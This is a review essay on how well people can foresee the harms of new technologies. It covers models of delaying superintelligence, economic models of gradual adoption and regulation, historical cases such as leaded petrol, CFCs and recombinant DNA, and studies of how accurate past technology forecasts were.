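Beckstead treated every danger except AI as one that builds up steadily. That is right for asteroids, since the chance of a collision grows with every year people spend on an unprotected planet. A risk that accumulates for as long as some condition lasts is a *state risk*. A *transition risk*, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from passing once through a change such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delay adds to state risk, and it lowers transition risk only if somebody uses the extra time to make the change safer.

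In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing extinction or a comparable disaster, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. For the state risks, he used estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), such as 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war and climate change. Together, the state risks came to about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

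McAleese concluded that speeding up superintelligence might reduce total risk if the transition risks from other dangerous technologies are larger than the risk from AI, or growing. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century. McAleese added Ord's figures for other and unforeseen man-made dangers and got a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI.

Comparing the totals is misleading, however, because a year's delay adds only that year's share of the 8% risk. If the 8% is spread evenly over a century, that share is 0.08 points, far less than the one point that McAleese expects a year of research to remove. By this reckoning, delay increases total risk mainly when it lets another dangerous technology arrive first. If engineered pandemics were about to become possible, and a superintelligence would have prevented them, waiting a year could add about 3 points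 of risk and remove only 1.

McAleese and Beckstead differ most in how much they assume a year of safety research reduces risk. McAleese estimates one percentage point, while Beckstead's example uses an eighth of a point. Neither had measurements to support his figure.

Gan (2026) builds his model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* around this unknown. He points out that a laboratory that merely slows down still passes through the same transitions, so its transition risk stays the same, but its state risk rises because it spends more months with each dangerous model in use. Slowing down therefore helps only if the laboratory does more safety research in the meantime.

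In Gan's model, a regulator wants to meet two limits. The monthly chance of catastrophe must stay below a ceiling of about 1%, and no stage of AI development may arrive more than 12 months late, in case a rival catches up. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the top human experts at almost every mental task, so the maximum delay gives researchers 30 months. By the end, the monthly risk without any safety research would be 57 times the ceiling, and researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes about 17 months even if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

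Gan proposes that the laboratory do safety research first and then repeat the development it would have done at full speed. This is possible because its computing power keeps growing. If computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to match the progress that would have taken half of it a year earlier, and it can use much of the rest for safety. When safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep the promises of both safety and speed, one version leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These percentages come from one scenario, which Gan fitted to the judgements of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, so a regulator can't use them to judge how dangerous AI is. They do show that a regulator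 who promises both safety and speed can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also make a general argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If a risky technology already exists, halting progress isn't safe. Suppose the world will spend 50 years at a stage of development where nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. The total risk from that stage is about 5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk falls to about 2.5%. Growth also makes people richer, and so willing to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of growth with the least risk is usually above zero and may be high.

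In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) acknowledged that faster progress can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration itself adds danger. That version is about speeding up all technologies equally, so it is little help to a funder choosing which ones to advance.

The case for speed is much stronger for someone who counts only people already alive, as Bostrom (2026) does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay would add about 0.75 percentage points to existing people's average risk of death. That is about 250 times McAleese's state risk and not much less than his guess at how much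 a year of research reduces risk. For many of the values he tries, Bostrom finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. In the online discussion of the paper, he says he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct moral view.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody uses the time to make a technology safer, because people may find out whether it is harmful before they commit to it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that it can be right to put off an irreversible decision even when acting now has a positive expected value. Claude Henry made a similar argument independently in the same year.

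Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being good, in which case it yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. Otherwise it does 12 units of harm in each period. Everyone will know which it is by the start of the second period, but adoption can't be reversed. Adopting it now has a positive expected value of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 24 = 2.4. Waiting gives up the first period but lets people adopt the technology in the second only if it is good, so its expected value is higher, at 0.6 × 10 = 6.

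The case for waiting depends on both irreversibility and learning, as the following table shows.

| | Adopt now | Wait one period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can't reverse adoption, and they learn | 2.4 | 6 |
| People can't reverse adoption, and they learn nothing | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| People can reverse adoption, and they learn | 7.2 | 6 |

Being able to wait and learn lowers the risk people should accept in adopting a technology now. If the choice is now or never, they should adopt this irreversible technology as long as the chance that it is harmful is below about 45%. If they can wait and learn, they should adopt it now only if that chance is below about 29%.

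It can be hard to tell whether a decision is reversible. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) discusses a form of geoengineering that cools the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles drop out within about five to ten years, so people could end the scheme by no longer replacing them. But if they stopped suddenly, perhaps because of a war or pandemic, temperatures would rise rapidly towards where they would have been without the scheme, which could do more harm than never having started. Waiting also does harm, because the planet goes on warming in the meantime.

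Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the idea to a technology that every part of the economy could use. The technology makes output grow faster but may lead to a disaster, such as an epidemic of disinformation, after which some industries can't go back to the old technology. The better the technology is, the more damage it does in a disaster. If a disaster is going to happen, it arrives at a random time, so each year without one slightly lowers the chance that one will ever happen. In their example, that chance starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

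They find that the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it would do the least damage. Adoption is usually slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In their example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, damages are one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the new technology can't give it up after a disaster. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula implies that after 30 years about 29% of industries should be using the new technology in the slower-growth case, but only 14% in the faster-growth case.

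There are two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly. The first is that its damage grows along with its power. The second is that when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the benefit lies far ahead, so a few years' delay hardly reduces it. But when damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

The second reason applies only if growth continues for a very long time. A government that cares about the next thirty years loses a good deal by waiting for most of them. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about a disaster at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. That is plausible for a misuse that experts can spot in a small trial, but wrong for a side effect that affects one user in 100,000, which people may notice only after millions have used the technology. In such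 cases early use in a few places may teach people more than waiting does, a possibility Acemoglu and Lensman leave to future work.

In the same model, a company that decides for itself when to adopt the technology does so too soon if it bears only part of the damage. The most harmful uses may come first if they do little damage to the companies that adopt them. A single tax on all users slows adoption but can't correct the order in which uses are adopted. A regulator can correct it with a *regulatory sandbox*, in which low-risk industries use the technology freely and the others must wait. But the regulator has to know roughly which industries are low-risk, which again requires a forecast of harm.

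In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn both by waiting and by using the technology more widely. They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in, setting it at the level she would choose if she ran the company herself with only her own information. The company may know more than she does, and if it stays below the cap, it probably has a good reason, since it could not scale back down if bad news came later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns.

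The proof requires that a harmful technology also harms the company, even if much less than it harms everyone else. A company that makes money from a harmful technology has no reason to stay below the cap, and the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

The models so far treat a technology as having one overall effect, but many technologies help both attackers and defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

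Suppose, for example, that a program has ten flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each independently have a chance *p* of finding each flaw. The defender repairs every flaw she finds, so the attacker gets in if he finds at least one that she missed. The chance that he finds a given flaw and she misses it is *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that he gets in is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

If both sides have poor tools and *p* is 1%, the attacker gets in about 9% of the time. If better tools raise *p* to 50%, he gets in 94% of the time. If even better tools raise *p* to 99%, his chance falls back to about 9%, because the defender has repaired nearly everything. Improving the tools is therefore harmful when they are poor and helpful when they are already good. A funder who supports better tools for finding flaws needs to know whether current tools are below or above the level at which the attacker's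 chance peaks, and how long they will stay near that level.

Defenders win in the end only because the number of flaws is limited and they can repair every one they find. If programmers keep adding new flaws, or users don't install the repairs, defenders may never get past the peak. The argument is weaker still for biological viruses, because a laboratory that discovers a dangerous virus can't remove the weakness in the human body that the virus exploits. Whether real computer security follows the pattern is an empirical question for later.

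### The unilateralist's curse

In most of these models, a single regulator or funder makes the decision. In reality, many people could fund or publish a piece of research, and often it goes ahead if any one of them chooses to do so. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) how this makes harmful projects more likely to go ahead, even when nobody is malicious or especially careless. Suppose ten funders independently judge a harmful project, each with a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one funds it. With twenty funders, that chance rises to 88%.

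Sandberg points out that the same effect helps beneficial projects. If a defensive technology is worth having and each of the ten funders has a 90% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is still a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. He takes this as a reason to concentrate on speeding up defensive technologies, since one funder who judges correctly can be enough to start such a project, while stopping a dangerous one requires every funder to refrain.

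Funders don't know in advance whether a project is harmful or good, but requiring two approvals can stop many harmful projects while blocking few good ones. Suppose each of ten funders has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project and a 50% chance of approving a good one. If one approval is enough, 65% of harmful projects and 99.9% of good ones go ahead. If two are required, those figures fall to 26% and 98.9%.

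Knowing what the others decided is even more useful. Suppose that good and harmful projects are equally common, and that a funder wants to support one after the other nine have turned it down. With the same figures, the odds are about 40 to 1 that the project is harmful. The nine refusals are such strong evidence only if the nine funders examined the project and judged it separately. If they all read the same report, they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agree, the chance that a harmful project goes ahead is back to 10%, but a good project has only a 50% chance.

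Dangerous projects can also go ahead when everybody judges them correctly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. When the market is large enough, the companies race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below that size. A government that limits the companies' resources could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another.

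## Historical cases of harms foreseen, harms missed and false alarms

Most of the formal models depend on guesses about technologies that nobody has built. For older technologies, we can compare the forecasts people left in letters, speeches and committee reports with what happened. If we keep track of who knew what at the time, the comparison can show when people can judge a technology in advance. It can also show how often people with the power to act ignored a sound judgement, which is a separate problem.

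### Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons

The American chemist Thomas Midgley helped create two of the most damaging products of the twentieth century. In the early 1920s, working for General Motors, he found that tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too soon. A few years later he helped invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which became standard in refrigerators and spray cans. Experts warned about leaded petrol before most drivers had bought it, but the first warning that CFCs would damage the ozone layer came more than forty years after their invention.

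Doctors had known since Roman times that lead is poisonous. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) describes how the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust from exhausts would hang in the air of busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked, Midgley replied that General Motors had given the matter serious thought but had no experimental data. He expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect. By 1925 lead had killed about a dozen workers at the plants and laboratories that handled the lead additive.

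At a conference that May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, a health official from Ohio, argued that 27 months of public use would already have revealed any poisoning. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive. A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. They found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might prove more dangerous and asked for further research.

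A study of that size could easily miss a serious problem. Even if all 252 people had worked with leaded petrol, there would have been a 60% chance that none of them had an illness that affected one exposed person in 500. Across the population of the United States in 1925, that rate would have meant more than 200,000 cases.

The Public Health Service never did the research the committee wanted, and for forty years Ethyl and General Motors ran and paid for all studies of the additive. Their leading expert, Robert Kehoe, found lead in factory workers who didn't handle it and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Critics objected that these workers breathed the same air as those who did handle it. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them too, and took this as confirmation. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that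 people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors had before the industrial revolution.

By the 1970s American cars were releasing at least 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. Lead damages children's intelligence and attention at doses that cause no obvious symptoms, and the amount in their blood fell quickly once governments began to phase out leaded petrol. Henderson had expected more recognisable poisoning, but he was right that the lead would harm people and that they would be slow to notice. A funder could have judged the additive harmful without knowing exactly what form the harm would take.

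Petrol blended with alcohol was also an alternative to leaded petrol. In 1921 Midgley drove a car on a 30% alcohol blend and praised it to fellow engineers, although he thought that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. By 1925 he and his employer were claiming that no alternative to lead existed. American military tests in 1933 found that a 20% alcohol blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

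A careful funder in 1930 would have made the wrong choice about CFCs. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, so they looked like an ideal substitute. As late as 1973, James Lovelock and his colleagues, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that the gases posed no conceivable hazard.

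A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified the hazard. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, and further reactions free it to destroy another, so one atom can destroy many thousands. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production.

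The forecasts were still incomplete after 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. No model had predicted it, because the models left out reactions on ice particles in polar clouds.

### Harms foreseen from theory

Scientists can sometimes recognise a danger before the technology exists. Sandberg gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose destructive power was foreseeable because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, while a chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per molecule.

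In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a five-kilogram uranium bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They added that its radiation would be deadly and that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima five years later was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT. Frisch and Peierls had thought that about one kilogram of uranium might be enough for a bomb, while the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64. Their conclusion still held because an aircraft could carry that much uranium.

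People foresaw how much harm nuclear weapons could do, but they could not calculate the weapons' effects on international politics, which Sandberg considers far less predictable. Some historians believe nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, and others think the world has been lucky to avoid a nuclear one. People therefore still can't agree on whether the technology has been good or bad on balance.

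The threat that quantum computers pose to encryption was also discovered through theory. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer factor very large numbers quickly. Much of the internet's security depends on factoring such numbers being practically impossible. The algorithm would break the public-key systems that let strangers agree on a secret key, but the ciphers that then scramble their messages would remain safe with longer keys. Sandberg's claim that a large quantum computer could crack nearly all current encryption is therefore too broad.

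The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for replacement systems in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. In March 2025 it chose another algorithm as a backup. A draft timetable from November 2024 would end the use of the vulnerable systems in US government standards by 2035. Good replacements now exist, but companies and governments still have to install them.

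The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for how much warning they need. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and a capable quantum computer arrives in *z* years. The replacement comes too late if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

because an eavesdropper can store messages now and read them later. A hospital that needs ten years to replace its systems, and whose records must stay secret for twenty, needs thirty years' warning. Shor's paper appeared thirty years before the first standards. The date of the threat is much harder to forecast than the threat itself. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 Gidney had reduced the estimate to under one million.

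Governments have occasionally banned a weapon because its harm was obvious from its design. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers intended to blind people, before any army had used one in battle. Sandberg quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which called it the first ban of this kind since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. The ban has probably held partly because few armies seem to have wanted such lasers.

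### Two failures of anticipation

Hiram Maxim, who invented the first fully automatic machine gun in the 1880s, made a well-known but wrong prediction about its effect on war. According to Sandberg, the writer Havelock Ellis asked him whether the gun would make war more terrible, and Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In 1914 the armies of Europe went to war with thousands of machine guns.

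The Polish financier Jan Bloch made a similar mistake to Maxim's, though he had no personal stake in the weapons. In 1898 he published a six-volume study predicting that modern firearms would force armies into trenches, and that a war between great powers would become a long stalemate, with economic ruin and social collapse at home. Much of this happened, but Bloch misjudged how governments would act. He thought such a war had become practically impossible because it would amount to suicide.

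By contrast, Soviet authorities underestimated the potential of the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work. In the early 1960s he developed a way to calculate how radar waves scatter from the edges of an object. According to Sandberg, officials told him it had no significant military or economic value, and censors allowed him to publish it. American engineers later had his book translated and used it to design stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar.

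This was understandable, because the theory alone was not enough to make a stealth aircraft. Engineers also needed fast computers to apply it to a whole aeroplane, and electronic flight controls to keep the resulting awkward shape in the air. A censor in 1962 would have had to foresee progress in both fields. Anyone who funds basic research has the same difficulty, because the effects of a result depend partly on inventions that other people have yet to make.

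### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might create dangerous microbes, such as common gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, which could escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

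The feared epidemics haven't happened. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives two interpretations. The scientists may have assessed the risk responsibly and reduced it, or they may have known so little that their assessment was a ritual, and they then gambled and were lucky.

Later events help to decide between these. Regulators began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, and laboratories have since done enormous numbers of these experiments with lighter precautions and without the harm that people feared. Most of them were therefore probably much safer than the biologists thought in 1974. This record is weaker evidence about the most hazardous experiments, which laboratories still do under strict containment or not at all. If the fear was mostly a false alarm, it did little damage, because the general pause lasted only about seven months.

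The organisers at Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then starting a large secret weapons programme that would use the new methods on dangerous microbes. The meeting produced sensible rules for accidents, but they did not address governments that wanted to cause harm.

### The search for false alarms

The European Environment Agency, a European Union body, published the best-known collection of such cases. The first volume, in 2001, contained 14 case studies, including asbestos and CFCs, and *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added many more. The agency presents the project as showing how damaging it can be to neglect or misuse the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments should sometimes act against a possible harm before they have proof.

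According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013), the editors chose topics with help from advisers and members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental and occupational health scientists, and looked for authors who had already studied the hazard in depth. For the first volume, they asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do, according to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*. Those questions suit a project about ignored warnings, but they make it likely that most cases will contain one. Nearly all the cases are missed harms. The editors of the first volume invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms, but received no suitable examples.

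Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap for the second volume in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and gathered 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% to 95%, that the risk did not exist. The following table gives their verdicts.

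| Verdict | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| People raised an alarm but regulators took no action | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

One of the four genuine false alarms was over saccharin, a sweetener. The United States required a warning label in 1977 because saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that the mechanism doesn't seem to apply to humans. In another, American officials had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because they expected a disease to ruin the crop again, but it did much less damage than they feared. In a third, American regulators were long reluctant to approve using radiation to kill germs in food.

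The fourth began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and several theories of the time suggested that another pandemic was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and officials suspended the programme over a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

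The alarm was false, but the decision may still have been reasonable. The vaccine programme had a budget of $135 million, while the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a similar loss, the programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%, or about 7% if it could have prevented half. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer, but others thought that distributing it would then take too long.

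Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms. Their list can't support this, because it contains only alleged false alarms and they didn't count missed harms in the same way. The proportion of false alarms within the list also depends heavily on which cases are counted. The four false alarms are less than 5% of all 88 cases, but 12.5% of the 32 that they classify as either a real risk or a false alarm.

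Their definition also excludes alarms that regulators ignored, even wrong ones such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies have refuted. This exclusion makes sense in a study of overregulation, but a study of prediction should count such claims as false alarms. Counting all 11 ignored alarms as false would raise the proportion to 15 out of 43, or 35%, which is too high because the alarm about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections, was correct.

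The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), objected that Hansen and Tickner's original analysis counted some risks as real without demonstrated harm. He thought, for example, that they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and had treated disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. A high standard for declaring something safe also leaves many cases undecided. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". They accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and published their full list so that others could check it.

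They also seem to apply their standard unevenly. They refuse to call the halt in building American nuclear power stations a false alarm, partly because nuclear power raises concerns about waste and cost as well as accidents. But they count food irradiation as a false alarm because they consider only its effects on consumers, although they can't rule out risks to workers.

Meynen (2013), in *Late lessons from early warnings*, recommends the second volume but criticises it for studying hazards in separate chapters. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* lists scares that the council considers baseless or exaggerated, and argues that a product's fate usually depended more on how much consumers valued it than on how dangerous it was. Like the agency's list, the council's is not a random sample, because the council looked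 specifically for unfounded fears.

### Which explanations fit the cases

Parson thinks industrial democracies have done well at managing familiar kinds of harm, complex systems in which operators build in many layers of protection, and hazards in scientific research, where public funders can impose conditions or halt the work. In his view, governments manage three types of risk badly: new mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond, and broad, vaguely defined capabilities.

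Parson's main example of a well-protected system is civilian nuclear power. He estimates that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards and projects 4,000 deaths from later cancers. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone, about three times as many. Parson adds that a few decades may be too short to judge a system whose worst accidents are very rare, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons remain serious problems.

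Sandberg thinks a risk is easier to foresee, whether or not anyone manages it, when it is linked to a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly or under control. For example, the cost of reading DNA has fallen steadily, so people can foresee that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible. Cars spread slowly, which gave engineers time to observe accidents and develop safety equipment.

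| Case | Parson's account | Sandberg's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaded petrol | Poor fit: a familiar harm, but control took about fifty years | Good fit: the risk came from the lead itself |
| CFCs | Partial fit: a new mechanism, but control was fairly quick once scientists had found it | Poor fit: decades of use revealed nothing |
| Atomic bomb | Poor fit: governments controlled the research and used that control to build the weapon | Good fit for its power, poor for its political effects |
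| Quantum computers and encryption | Good fit so far: people understand the threat and are replacing the vulnerable systems | Good fit: the risk follows from what the machine can compute |
| Recombinant DNA | Good fit: scientists could pause the research | Poor fit: a defining feature suggested a harm that hasn't appeared |
| Machine gun | Good fit: its effect on war depended on governments | Good fit for its killing power, poor for its effect on war |
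| Ufimtsev's theory | Good fit: a broad capability with no obvious use | Good fit: none of the conditions clearly held |

Parson expects newly discovered mechanisms of harm to cause more delay and conflict than familiar ones. Leaded petrol and CFCs fit this expectation worst. Governments agreed to limit CFCs, whose mechanism was new, 13 years after the first warning, but they took about fifty years to start removing lead, a familiar poison, from petrol. Climate change also fits poorly. Parson notes that scientists have understood its basic mechanism for more than a century, and he blames most of the apparent scientific controversy on interests opposed to controls. A familiar mechanism evidently doesn't help much when powerful industries depend on the product. CFCs were easier to limit because only a few companies made them, and some of them could expect to sell the replacements.

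Sandberg's first condition is harder to test than it seems, because in hindsight nearly every harm follows from some defining feature. CFCs reach the ozone layer because they are so stable, which is also why people thought them safe. The condition is useful only if somebody already knows how the feature could cause harm. Even then, as with recombinant DNA, a plausible mechanism may be weak evidence that the harm is likely. A funder deciding whether to treat work that makes viruses spread more easily as dangerous would want to know how often laboratories have accidents, as well as what such a virus could do.

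Slow diffusion also helps only if people can detect the harm, which requires measuring the right thing and comparing exposed people with others who really are unexposed. A car crash is easy to notice because it happens where the car is, usually within seconds of the mistake. But ozone loss happened far above the people using spray cans, and leaded petrol spread so widely that even Kehoe's supposedly unexposed workers had lead in their bodies.

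In these cases, people judged direct physical effects fairly well, such as the power of the atomic bomb, the toxicity of lead and the killing power of the machine gun. They were much worse at judging how governments would behave, or what an idea would make possible when combined with later inventions.

### What a collection of cases can't show

A single clear success, such as Frisch and Peierls's calculation, refutes the claim that nobody can foresee a technology's effects. But a funder can't learn from famous cases how often forecasts are right. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 technologies turn out to be seriously harmful, and critics warned about 40 of those and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the harmful technologies will find an early warning in 80% of cases and may conclude that governments should have listened. But only 40 of the 230 warnings, or about 17%, were correct.

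Hindsight adds a further bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, and they rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to judge as if they didn't know it. Historians who know that leaded petrol harmed millions of children may find Henderson's warning more convincing than a fair-minded official could have in 1925. They are also less likely to look up confident warnings from the same period about products that turned out to be harmless.

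Mazur, a sociologist, used a better design in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) because his cases included both true and false warnings. He took 31 public alarms about technology from 1948 to 1971 and used a generation of later evidence to judge which had been justified. He then looked for differences between the two groups that people could have noticed at the time, such as who first raised the alarm, what biases its main supporters had and how the media covered it. But his cases came from an earlier collection whose compilers had narrowed more than 200 episodes to 45 without strict criteria. A collection of public alarms also leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet, such as the harm from CFCs before 1974.

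Researchers can avoid much of this bias by checking warnings recorded before the outcome was known. For example, the European Environment Agency warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that mobile phones might cause head cancers, especially in young people (Needleman and Gee). In a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization, Ken Karipidis and colleagues found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even after ten or more years of use.

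## How well forecasters, assessment offices and surveyed experts have judged technologies

Several researchers have worked through collections of old technology forecasts, checking as many as they could, including forgotten ones. The share they counted as correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that difference comes from which forecasts they chose and what they accepted as correct.

A forecaster can predict whether a technology will work, when it will arrive, what it will do to society, or whether those effects will be good on balance. Someone who correctly predicted in 1967 that businesses everywhere would use computers by 2000 may have had no idea what computers would do to office jobs, let alone whether people would be better off. Funders need all four kinds of forecast, but researchers have mostly checked the first two. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science,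 define technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread of something useful, but not its effects on society.

### Whether a technology will work and when it will arrive

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the forecasts. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the eight panellists worked independently, using a scale on which 1 meant "Bingo", 3 meant "Not Yet" and 5 meant "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

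The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap and reasonably effective missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright suggests that the costs of computing and communication were already falling steadily in 1967, so a forecaster only had to assume they would go on falling.

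It's hard to know how impressive 45% is, because nobody asked other experts the same questions in 1967. "Pervasive business use of computers" may have seemed obvious, since companies were already buying computers by the thousand. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to criticise. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also made a separate list of less likely innovations, and gave some of those odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they probably thought each of the 100 on the main list was more than 83% likely. A funder who believed them would have expected at least 38 more successes than the judges found.

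Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, paid more attention to timing. They checked about 300 forecasts and counted one as successful only if the event happened and the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods did.

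The 14% is easy to misread because a forecast counts as a failure whether the technology took 14 years instead of the expected ten or never arrived. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods that used numerical data were best at predicting when. A funder who wants to know whether a hazard will ever need a defence needs only the first kind of prediction, but one who wants the defence to arrive before the hazard needs both.

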